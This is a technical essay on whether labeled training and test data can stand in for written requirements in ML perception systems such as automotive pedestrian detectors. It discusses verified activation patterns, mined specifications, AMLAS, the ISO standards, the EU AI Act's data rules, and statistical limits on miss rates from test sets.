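Geng and colleagues propose defining the region by which neurons in the network are active. A ReLU neuron is active if its input is positive and inactive otherwise. To build an activation pattern for the digit 1, they run the training images of that digit through the network and record which neurons are nearly always active and which are nearly always inactive. With a cutoff of 99 percent, a neuron that is active for 995 of 1,000 images must be active, one that is active for 4 must be inactive, and one that is active for 600 can be either. The region consists of every possible image that matches this pattern, even if its pixels are very different from those of every training image.

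A verifier then tries to prove that the network answers "1" for all of them. The proof succeeded for a network with four layers of 256 neurons. The pattern matched 959 of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1, or 84 percent, and no test image with another label. The 84 percent applies only to this digit, although the paper's abstract gives it as the result for MNIST. At the same cutoff, the pattern for 8 matched 71 percent of the test images of 8.

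A looser pattern covers more images, but it is harder to prove that the network classifies all of them correctly. When Geng and colleagues kept only the neurons that were in the same state for every training image of a digit, the pattern for 1 covered 99 percent of the test images. But the verifier found misclassified images that matched these patterns, even within a distance of 0.2 of a training image, and images that matched the patterns of two digits. When the researchers also kept neurons that were in the same state for at least 99 percent of a digit's training images, they proved that no image can match two patterns.

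A follow-up paper, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), removed neurons from the patterns one at a time and kept each removal if the proof still succeeded. A pattern with fewer conditions covers a larger region. The table shows results for the three digits reported in the paper's main text.

| Digit | Neurons in original pattern | Test images covered | Neurons in minimal pattern | Test images covered |
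|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 71.5% | 480 | 98.8% |
| 1 | 745 | 70.1% | 491 | 98.6% |
| 4 | 712 | 75.2% | 506 | 97.5% |

Neighborhoods with a radius of 0.2 again covered none. The original pattern for 1 covers 70 percent here, compared with 84 percent in the earlier paper, although both used the 99 percent cutoff and a network of the same design. The difference doesn't affect the main result, but coverage seems to vary with the details of the setup. The search is slow because it calls the verifier once for each neuron in the original pattern. Verifying VGG-19, an image classifier from 2014, was infeasible, so the researchers only checked that the estimated patterns rejected the altered images they had generated.

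Covering nearly all unseen test images is an advance over covering none. Geng and colleagues suggest that a pattern covering every image of a class could serve as a "machine-checkable definition" of the class, but this depends on where the pattern comes from.

Suppose annotators skipped wheelchair users in the data used to train a pedestrian detector. Few images of wheelchair users will produce the detector's "pedestrian" pattern. The verifier may still prove that every image with the pattern gets the answer "pedestrian", because the proof covers only those images. The proof can't show that images of wheelchair users without the pattern should be included, because the pattern only describes what this network classifies as a pedestrian. The pattern also refers to individual neurons, so it can't be used to check another network, or the same one after retraining. Hoare's postcondition for division,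 by contrast, can be used to check any program that divides.

Labels still connect a pattern to the world. They determine which training images are used to build it, and labeled test images show how much of the class it covers. If a team checked coverage separately for wheelchair users and found that the pattern matched 10 percent of them, it would have relied on labels to find that gap.

Newer work from the same group, *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025), makes patterns easier to read without changing this. It turns neuron activity into logical rules and ties them to things people understand, such as keywords in a tweet. One measure of its success is fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules give the same answer as the network. Fidelity is the right measure for an explanation, but when rules serve as a specification, a mismatch has to count as the network's error.

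Patterns seem more useful as a warning. A car could treat a detection with caution when the image doesn't match the pattern for its class, though with the original pattern for 1 this would flag 16 percent of ordinary test images. Patterns can also help audit labels. The digit labeled 7 that looks like a 1 was found because it matched the verified pattern for 1.

### Properties mined from data and older algorithms

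Other researchers derive properties without looking inside the network, mostly for networks that control computer systems. One such network picks the quality of the next few seconds of a video stream. People can write some properties for it by hand, for example that it should eventually stop choosing the lowest resolution if the video downloads faster than it plays. But such rules cover only a few situations.

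In *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) take the rules from the long-used, handwritten algorithms that the networks replace. They collect records of what several of these algorithms did, keep the situations in which the algorithms together rule out at least one choice, and group similar situations. Each group becomes a property requiring the network, when its inputs lie in certain ranges, to make a choice that at least one of the algorithms made there. Using several algorithms reduces the risk of copying one algorithm's flaws. Chaudhary and colleagues still describe the results as guidance, since a network that always agreed with the old algorithms could never improve on them.

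*AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) generates specifications from labeled data alone. It trains a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data by whether one input is above or below some value. Each branch ends in a set of ranges, such as "input 1 between 0.2 and 0.5 and input 2 between 0.3 and 0.7", and the outputs that occurred there. Together, these form a property. It also calculates a lower bound on each property's accuracy. With 50,000 examples, a property with a measured accuracy of 97 percent has a true accuracy of at least 96.45 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

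That guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the error rate counts violations as a share of the whole data set. A property that applies to 500 of the 50,000 examples and is wrong for 250 of those still has a measured accuracy of 99.5 percent. The calculation also assumes that the property was fixed before anyone saw the data, but the tree derives it from the same examples. Teams that use such properties should test each one on new data and count only the cases to which it applies.

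Both methods suit network control better than images because network control has a few named inputs. An engineer can read a property about a range of download times and reject it if it is wrong. A camera image has millions of inputs, and an engineer can't relate "pixel 40,212 is between 0.2 and 0.5" to pedestrians. Dividing each input into ten ranges gives a million combinations for six inputs and 10^784 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. Decision trees avoid most of that growth, but their rules would still be about single pixels. For images, there is also no trusted older algorithm to learn from. Chaudhary and colleagues compare the role of their reference algorithms to that of human perception in image classification, and for a perception team, the labels are the record of human perception.

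In a car, mined or handwritten properties suit the components after the detector better than the detector itself. A path predictor receives positions, speeds and classes, so an engineer can write that if a pedestrian is 5 meters from the lane and moving at less than 2 meters per second, the predictor must not place them in the lane within one second. Such a property is easy to read and justify. But the predictor receives the class "pedestrian" as an input, so whether the property covers someone in a wheelchair depends on the annotation guideline.

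## Deciding whether labeled data can count as a requirement

A supplier of a pedestrian detector may give the carmaker two million labeled boxes and argue that these are the requirement, because nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like. The carmaker's safety reviewer has to accept or reject that argument. The reviewer is working toward a safety case, a documented argument that connects the car's hazards to its safety requirements and to the evidence that the software meets them. If labeled images replace the requirements, the reviewer needs to know what the detector must do on every other image.

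### What a requirement has to do

A demand counts as a requirement if someone can trace it to a need and check whether the system meets it. In perception, it also has to cover scenes that nobody has recorded yet, and a reviewer must be able to tell from reading it which cases it leaves out. Salay and Czarnecki ask for more, with four criteria for a specification: it abstracts a large, possibly infinite, set of cases, it has a formally defined meaning, a person who studies it can grasp the limits of the set, and software can reason about it automatically. Hoare's definition of division meets all four.

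What a supplier calls "the data" usually includes a guideline, training labels and test labels, which meet the criteria to different degrees.

| Criterion | Annotation guideline | Training labels | Test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers scenes nobody has recorded | Yes, wherever it has a rule | No | Only through a statistical estimate |
| A reviewer can read it | Yes | One label at a time | One label at a time |
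| Traces to a need | If it records reasons | Only through the guideline | Through the guideline and the pass mark |
| Someone can check the detector against it | Only with people to judge each image | Yes, but the detector was fitted to them | Yes, automatically |

The guideline comes closest to a definition. Its rule that a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian applies to every such person, and a reviewer who disagrees can object before anyone labels an image. If each rule has a rationale, as in DARS, the reviewer can also trace the rule to a need. But the rule's meaning isn't formal, because only a person can apply it to an image. A guideline also contains no figure for how often the detector has to be right.

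Training labels are the hardest to review as a requirement. A reviewer can read any single label, but two million boxes include no written rule about wheelchair users that the reviewer could object to. To learn how the labels treat wheelchair users, the reviewer has to find examples in the data and count how often each label was used.

Software can compare a detector's output with test labels overnight, but the labels define the right answer only for their own images. If the team drew those images at random from the conditions of use, however, it can use the results to estimate how the detector will do on other images.

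A team can build a requirement from the guideline and a pass mark, such as "In daylight and dry weather, the detector finds at least 99.9 percent of the pedestrians within 50 meters, as version 3 of the guideline defines them." The guideline defines "pedestrian", and the test labels provide evidence of whether the detector meets the requirement. The training labels aren't part of the requirement, so the supplier could replace all of them without changing what the carmaker asked for.

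### The case against the training set

Salay and Czarnecki object to treating a training set as a specification partly because a training set is finite, while a specification applies to infinitely many inputs. Nothing guarantees that the set represents the inputs the car will meet. The cases that matter most for safety are often rare, so a set that mirrors ordinary traffic contains few of them. Conditions also change after the team has collected its data. For example, a set collected before rental scooters arrived in a city contains few people riding them.

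They also argue that fitting a model to the labels doesn't verify it, because the trained model is "correct by construction" on the training set, as far as the model and the learning algorithm allow. A program that stored two million images with their labels and answered "no pedestrian" to any other image would agree perfectly with the training set, but it would never brake for anyone on the road. Real networks do much better than this, but their agreement with the training labels doesn't show it.

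They estimate that about half of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 are unusable without a specification. They also calculated what happens when a specification exists but nobody can interpret the network's inner workings. Weighted by how strongly the standard recommends them, about 97 percent of the testing methods remain usable, but only 26 percent of the verification methods do. A complete definition of "pedestrian" would therefore make nearly all the testing methods usable but leave most of the verification methods unusable.

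The argument about fitting doesn't apply to test labels that the developers kept away from the model. The argument about finite size still applies, but a random sample can support a conclusion about a much larger population. So the 2018 case is strong against training labels and considerably weaker against a well-drawn test set.

### Data as source code

Others give the data a more important role. The best-known statement of this view is the 2017 essay *Software 2.0* by Andrej Karpathy, who then led AI development at Tesla. He describes a neural network's source code as the network's architecture and the dataset that defines the desired behavior, which training compiles into the finished program. Some of this is now a common view in the industry. Heyn and colleagues write that automotive engineers no longer express all logic in source code, and that a learned component infers its rules from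 data.

One practitioner interviewed by Habibullah and colleagues said it would be impossible to capture the behavior of an autonomous vehicle with requirements. That person's team would start with a rough set and learn through real-world testing how the vehicle should behave. Another compared the work to test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests first and then write code that passes them. The best argument for letting labels stand in for a requirement is that people often find out what they want by looking at cases, and a labeled case records the decision where everyone can see it.

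The comparison with source code is useful, but it doesn't make the data a requirement, because source code isn't one either. Reviewers check code against a statement of what it should do. If the dataset is the code, it needs such a statement too, and the annotation guideline is the closest thing to one. Training also differs from compiling, which is supposed to preserve the meaning of the source. Two training runs on the same labels with different random seeds can produce detectors that agree on the training images but disagree about a person half hidden behind a van, and the labels don't determine which detector is right.

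Test-driven development has a similar gap. A programmer can cheat on a test by storing its expected answer, but colleagues can see this by reading the code. Nobody can read a network that way, so the tests have to include images the developers have never seen.

### Partial specifications with data set requirements

Salay and Czarnecki propose a middle course that limits what a team may learn from data. If engineers can specify a safety requirement completely, as with "detect obstacles within 10 meters", they have to program it. For the other safety requirements, the team writes the strongest partial specification it can, along with requirements on the training, validation and test data. A reviewer then checks that the partial specification and the data requirements together cover the component's inputs adequately.

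The partial specification can be used in ways that labels can't. In one of their examples, when a detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence, a simple programmed rule takes over and treats the object as a pedestrian if it is less than 8 feet tall. The rule would not work as a detector because it also accepts fire hydrants, but as a fallback it errs on the safe side.

Data set requirements cover what the rules leave open. Salay and Czarnecki ask for enough data from every part of the input domain, and for more where an error would be more dangerous. The quotas for wheelchair users and children in the emergency-brake example's negotiation card are requirements of this kind. A reviewer can read them, trace them to a hazard and check by counting whether the data meet them. But a detector trained on data that meet every quota may still miss children, so the quotas don't replace a requirement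 on the detector itself.

The two parts also depend on the guideline. One suggestion is to generate new training images from an invariant, for instance by adding artificial snow to labeled scenes and keeping the labels. But if, under the guideline, annotators skip people who are less than 20 percent visible, and the added snow hides 85 percent of a pedestrian, the old label breaks the guideline. The software that adds the snow therefore has to check how much of each person it has covered.

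### A pedestrian crossing, from hazard to label

AMLAS, from the University of York, is the most detailed public method for connecting these pieces. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, from the safety requirements of the whole system to the deployment of the trained model. At each stage, the team adds evidence to a safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a pedestrian emergency brake and counts 34 pieces of evidence.

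The running example is a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The system-level requirement is that at 50 meters from the crossing, the detector identifies pedestrians on or close to it in their correct position. This requirement has nothing about machine learning in it. The corresponding requirement for the model is that no box may be more than 10 percent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. There are also performance requirements, such as a position within 5 pixels of the true one and an accuracy of at least 0.93 in identifying whether a person is present, and robustness requirements, such as working in all expected light and for any pose.

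A reviewer can read each step and ask why it follows from the one before, which is impossible with a set of images. The steps also show how much can go wrong in the translation. The 10 percent rule is only a partial specification because it limits only oversized boxes, so a detector that draws tiny boxes, or none at all, satisfies it. "The whole pedestrian" implies full-extent boxes, so annotators who drew only the visible part would have produced the wrong labels for this requirement.

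The tolerance is also hard to check. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 0.6 meters wide is 12 pixels wide at 50 meters, and 10 percent of that is 1.2 pixels. In Kognic's experiment, box edges could be 2 pixels off even on fully visible objects, so at this distance the labels can't reliably show whether a box meets the rule.

A sideways error of 5 pixels corresponds to 25 cm at 50 meters, which is probably good enough. But if the software estimates distance from the position of the feet, with a camera 1.5 m above the road, a vertical error of 5 pixels puts the pedestrian at 43 or 60 meters instead of 50. The same requirement is therefore strict about sideways position and loose about distance, and only someone who knows how the planner uses the position can say whether it is acceptable.

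The figure of 0.93 needs the most care because accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, including "nobody is there". If the crossing is empty in 95 of 100 images, a detector that always answers "nobody" has an accuracy of 0.95 and passes. Hawkins and colleagues warn in the same guidance that relying too heavily on a single measure can produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria but still behave in unintended ways. They also want the team to validate the requirements before training anything, through expert review or simulation. In a simulation, the team could give the car a detector that misses 7 percent of pedestrians and see whether the car still stops in time.

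The team uses these requirements to derive others for the data, under four headings: relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. Relevance means, for example, that images come from a camera mounted where the car's camera will be. Completeness means that they cover the expected range of conditions, such as all times of day, and balance concerns how many examples each condition gets. Accuracy applies to the labels, among other things. If the system has to place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position, annotators need to know which point on the body to mark, so the example rule has them record the extremity closest to the roadway.

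This rule suits a planner that has to know whether anyone is about to enter the road, but it doesn't specify whether annotators should mark the hidden foot or the nearest visible part when a parked van hides the foot closest to the road. If the team wants positions accurate to 50 cm along the road at a distance of 50 meters, no rule for labeling a single camera image is enough, because a one-pixel error at the feet already shifts the estimated distance by more than 1.5 m. The reference positions would have to come from lidar.

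Hawkins and colleagues concede that complete data coverage is impossible for most practical systems. Their example is a system that recognizes 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of occlusion, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. They ask the team to record and justify the gaps. Even one image per combination would show very little about how often the system fails on that combination.

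In their guidance, Hawkins and colleagues say that people often see machine-learning requirements as implicit in the data, and that this vagueness is part of machine learning's appeal. But they consider it a serious problem for rare events such as accidents, and still expect concrete safety requirements. They hold that the data alone can't guarantee that a model meets those requirements; the data only have to be good enough to make such a model possible.

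### Requirements set by human performance

Someone who accepts all this still has to decide how well the detector should cope with frost, glare or noise. Hu and colleagues take the answer from people. Their tolerance limits, which they measured by showing participants altered images for a fifth of a second, lead to two requirements:

- Correctness preservation: on images altered up to the human limit, the network is at least as accurate as on the originals.
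- Prediction preservation: within the limit, the network keeps its answers as consistently as it does when the alteration is minimal.

The second requirement needs no reference labels, because it compares the network's answers only with each other. A carmaker could therefore apply it to millions of unlabeled images from its own test drives. But like any invariant, it allows consistently wrong answers, so it has to accompany a requirement that uses labels.

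This approach does well on the criteria for a requirement. It covers alterations and images that nobody has tried, as long as the new images resemble those in the experiment. Its basic idea, that the system should see what a person can see, is easy to read. Hu and colleagues trace each alteration to a checklist of hazards for computer vision, and software does the checking. Setting each limit takes far less human time than labeling a training set. The 5,000 answers for one alteration take 1,000 seconds of viewing, while labeling 100,000 images three times at two seconds each takes about 600,000 seconds.

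None of the 13 networks they tested met the requirements with 95 percent confidence, but this says less about the networks than it seems to. ResNet50, a common image classifier, was right on 99.53 percent of the original images and 99.08 percent of the noisy ones, a gap of 0.45 percentage points. The check requires

gap + 1.645 × standard deviation ≤ 0,

and the standard deviation was 0.61 points. With that much spread, a network would have to do a full point better on the noisy images than on the originals, and from 99.53 percent there is less than half a point to gain. A larger sample would make the check fairer.

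The limits also need checking before anyone puts them into a contract. For brightness, the paper gives a limit of 0.80 in one place and 0.87 in another. Participants saw each image for only a fifth of a second, and a driver who watches a frosty scene for two seconds may recognize things they missed, so the requirement could excuse a network for failing where a driver would succeed. Participants judged only whether an image showed a car, so a limit for pedestrians would need its own experiment, and they would need to be told whether a person on a scooter counts as a pedestrian under the guideline.

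Human performance thus determines how much disturbance a detector has to tolerate. It doesn't define the class or set a required level of performance on clear images. A network that finds 60 percent of pedestrians in good weather meets the first requirement if it also finds 60 percent in frost.

### What standards and the law ask of the data

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. A detector that overlooks a wheelchair user may be working as its developers built it, and such cases fall under a companion standard, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles and treats the AI system's safety requirements separately from its datasets. Salay and Czarnecki make the same division, as does AMLAS.

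In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has begun with systems that assist a human. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the agency's concept paper on these "Level 1" applications as its first usable guidance for safety-related machine learning. This is a cautious start, because a pilot who can check a suggestion may catch a mistake that comes from the labels. Under AMLAS, a team also considers human oversight when deciding how much to demand of the learned component. An emergency brake that acts by itself has no person checking its decisions, so its labels have to meet a higher standard.

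The EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk AI systems to be relevant, to represent the conditions of use well enough and, to the best extent possible, to be "free of errors and complete in view of the intended purpose". Providers must also manage the data properly, which covers annotation and labeling as well as assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. An annotation guideline is the obvious place to write those assumptions down, though the article doesn't explicitly require one.

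The article treats data as something that has to meet requirements, not as the requirement itself. The words "in view of the intended purpose" also make it stricter than an audit against the guideline. If annotators perfectly follow a guideline that excludes people lying in the road, the labels contain no errors by the guideline's standard but are plainly incomplete for an emergency brake.

"Free of errors" is harder to apply when experts disagree. Only 35 percent of the larger nodules in the lung database were marked by all four radiologists, so no set of labels would satisfy all of them. The qualifier "to the best extent possible" allows for such disagreement. The Commission's short summary above the legal text omits that qualifier, so anyone writing a contract should work from the article itself.

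Representativeness is easier to test. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting kidney failure whose training data were 93.6 percent male, although hospitals would use it for women too. A reviewer can find a gap like that by counting, without medical knowledge.

The obligations don't apply yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the dates in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Companies that follow those standards can presume they comply with the Act. By October 2026 only the standard on quality management had appeared, so there is still no official numerical limit on label errors.

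Article 10 doesn't apply directly to a carmaker's pedestrian detector. The Act's rules for AI in products work together with the product laws in Section A of its Annex I, but the 2024 text lists the laws on motor vehicles and civil aviation in Section B. For Section B, the Act leaves the detailed rules to later legislation for each sector. A carmaker can still use the article as a checklist.

### What 3,000 test labels can show

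Whatever the standard, the argument usually ends with a test on labeled images. Suppose a team draws 3,000 independent pedestrians at random from the conditions in which the car will drive, and the detector finds every one. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

With 95 percent confidence, the miss rate is therefore at most about 0.1 percent. When there are no misses, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of pedestrians. One miss among the 3,000 would raise the limit to 0.16 percent, and two would raise it to 0.21 percent.

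This result covers only pedestrians who have a label. Suppose annotators overlooked 2 percent of all pedestrians. The 3,000 labeled people are then 98 percent of about 3,061, and the test contains no information about the other 61. If the detector misses all of them, the limit becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021,

or 2.1 percent, which is 21 times as high as the figure in the test report.

If the annotators who labeled the test images also labeled the training images, the detector has learned to treat the people they overlook as background. If it does find some of these people in the test images, the scoring software counts each one as a false alarm. An engineer who sees many false alarms may raise the confidence threshold and so make the system ignore real people.

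More test data hardly helps. The table shows the upper limit on the true miss rate when the detector finds every labeled pedestrian.

| Labeled pedestrians, none missed | All pedestrians labeled | 0.5% unlabeled | 2% unlabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.49% | 2.97% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.60% | 2.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.51% | 2.01% |

If 2 percent of pedestrians are unlabeled, a team that labels 27,000 more lowers the limit by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so it would do better to spend the money looking for unlabeled people. Two percent is also not high, since the relabeling of KITTI found missing objects equal to between 1 and 57 percent of the original labels, depending on which objects were counted.

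The limit also depends on the examples being independent, and boxes of the same person are not. At two labeled frames a second, a person who stays in view for five seconds gets ten boxes. A test set of 3,000 boxes may show only 300 people, and the limit on the miss rate is then 1 percent. The limit is much higher for rare groups. If wheelchair users are as rare as in nuScenes, a test set with 3,000 adults will include about 7 of them, and a detector that finds all 7 could still have a miss rate of 35 percent for that group.

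How a team chooses test images also limits what it can conclude from them. Hawkins and colleagues want a separate team to collect verification data that push the model until it fails, and to hide the details from the developers so that they can't tune the model to those cases. Such a set is good for exposing failures, but it contains far more hard cases than ordinary traffic does, so a team needs a random sample to estimate how often failures occur on the road.

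Changing the reference labels can change a model's test result even if the model stays the same. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye images in which a model's errors fell by 30 percent when researchers scored it against labels that three specialists had settled by discussion instead of majority vote.

Even perfect test labels aren't enough on their own to show that a car is safe. One practitioner interviewed by Habibullah and colleagues gave no more than one collision in a billion hours as an example of a top-level requirement. If a car had to detect ten pedestrians an hour to avoid hitting them, it could miss no more than one in ten billion, and to show this a team would have to test it on about 30 billion labeled pedestrians without a miss. Another interviewee described the usual answer as running several sensors and algorithms in parallel, so that they are unlikely to miss the same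 person. If two detectors each miss 0.1 percent of people independently, both will miss only one person in a million. But if both learned from labels that leave out the same people, their misses coincide and the second detector adds little. A programmed obstacle detector doesn't learn from labels, so it doesn't share this weakness.

### Questions for a dataset offered as a requirement

A reviewer who receives a dataset in place of a written requirement can ask the supplier:

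- Which version of the guideline did the annotators follow, and can I read it? Without it, nobody can distinguish a label error from a labeling convention.
- Which hazard or system function does each class and box rule serve? A rule with no answer may have come from an older dataset with a different purpose.
- What should the detector do in a case that the guideline doesn't cover, and who decides?
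- Which parts of the requirement could you program or state as a rule instead? The labels should only have to define what is left.
- How did you choose the test images, and how do they compare with the roads, weather and speeds in the operational design domain?
- How many different people are in the test set, in total and in each group that detectors often miss?
- What share of the pedestrians in the test images have no label, and how did you find out? An audit by the same annotators under the same guideline is likely to repeat their omissions.
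- Who saw the test results during development, and how often did someone change the model afterward?
- Where did the pass mark come from, and would the car still be safe with a detector that only just reaches it?
- If you replaced all the training labels tomorrow, what would the detector still have to do? If the supplier can't answer this, the dataset isn't standing in for a written requirement, because nobody has decided what the requirement is.
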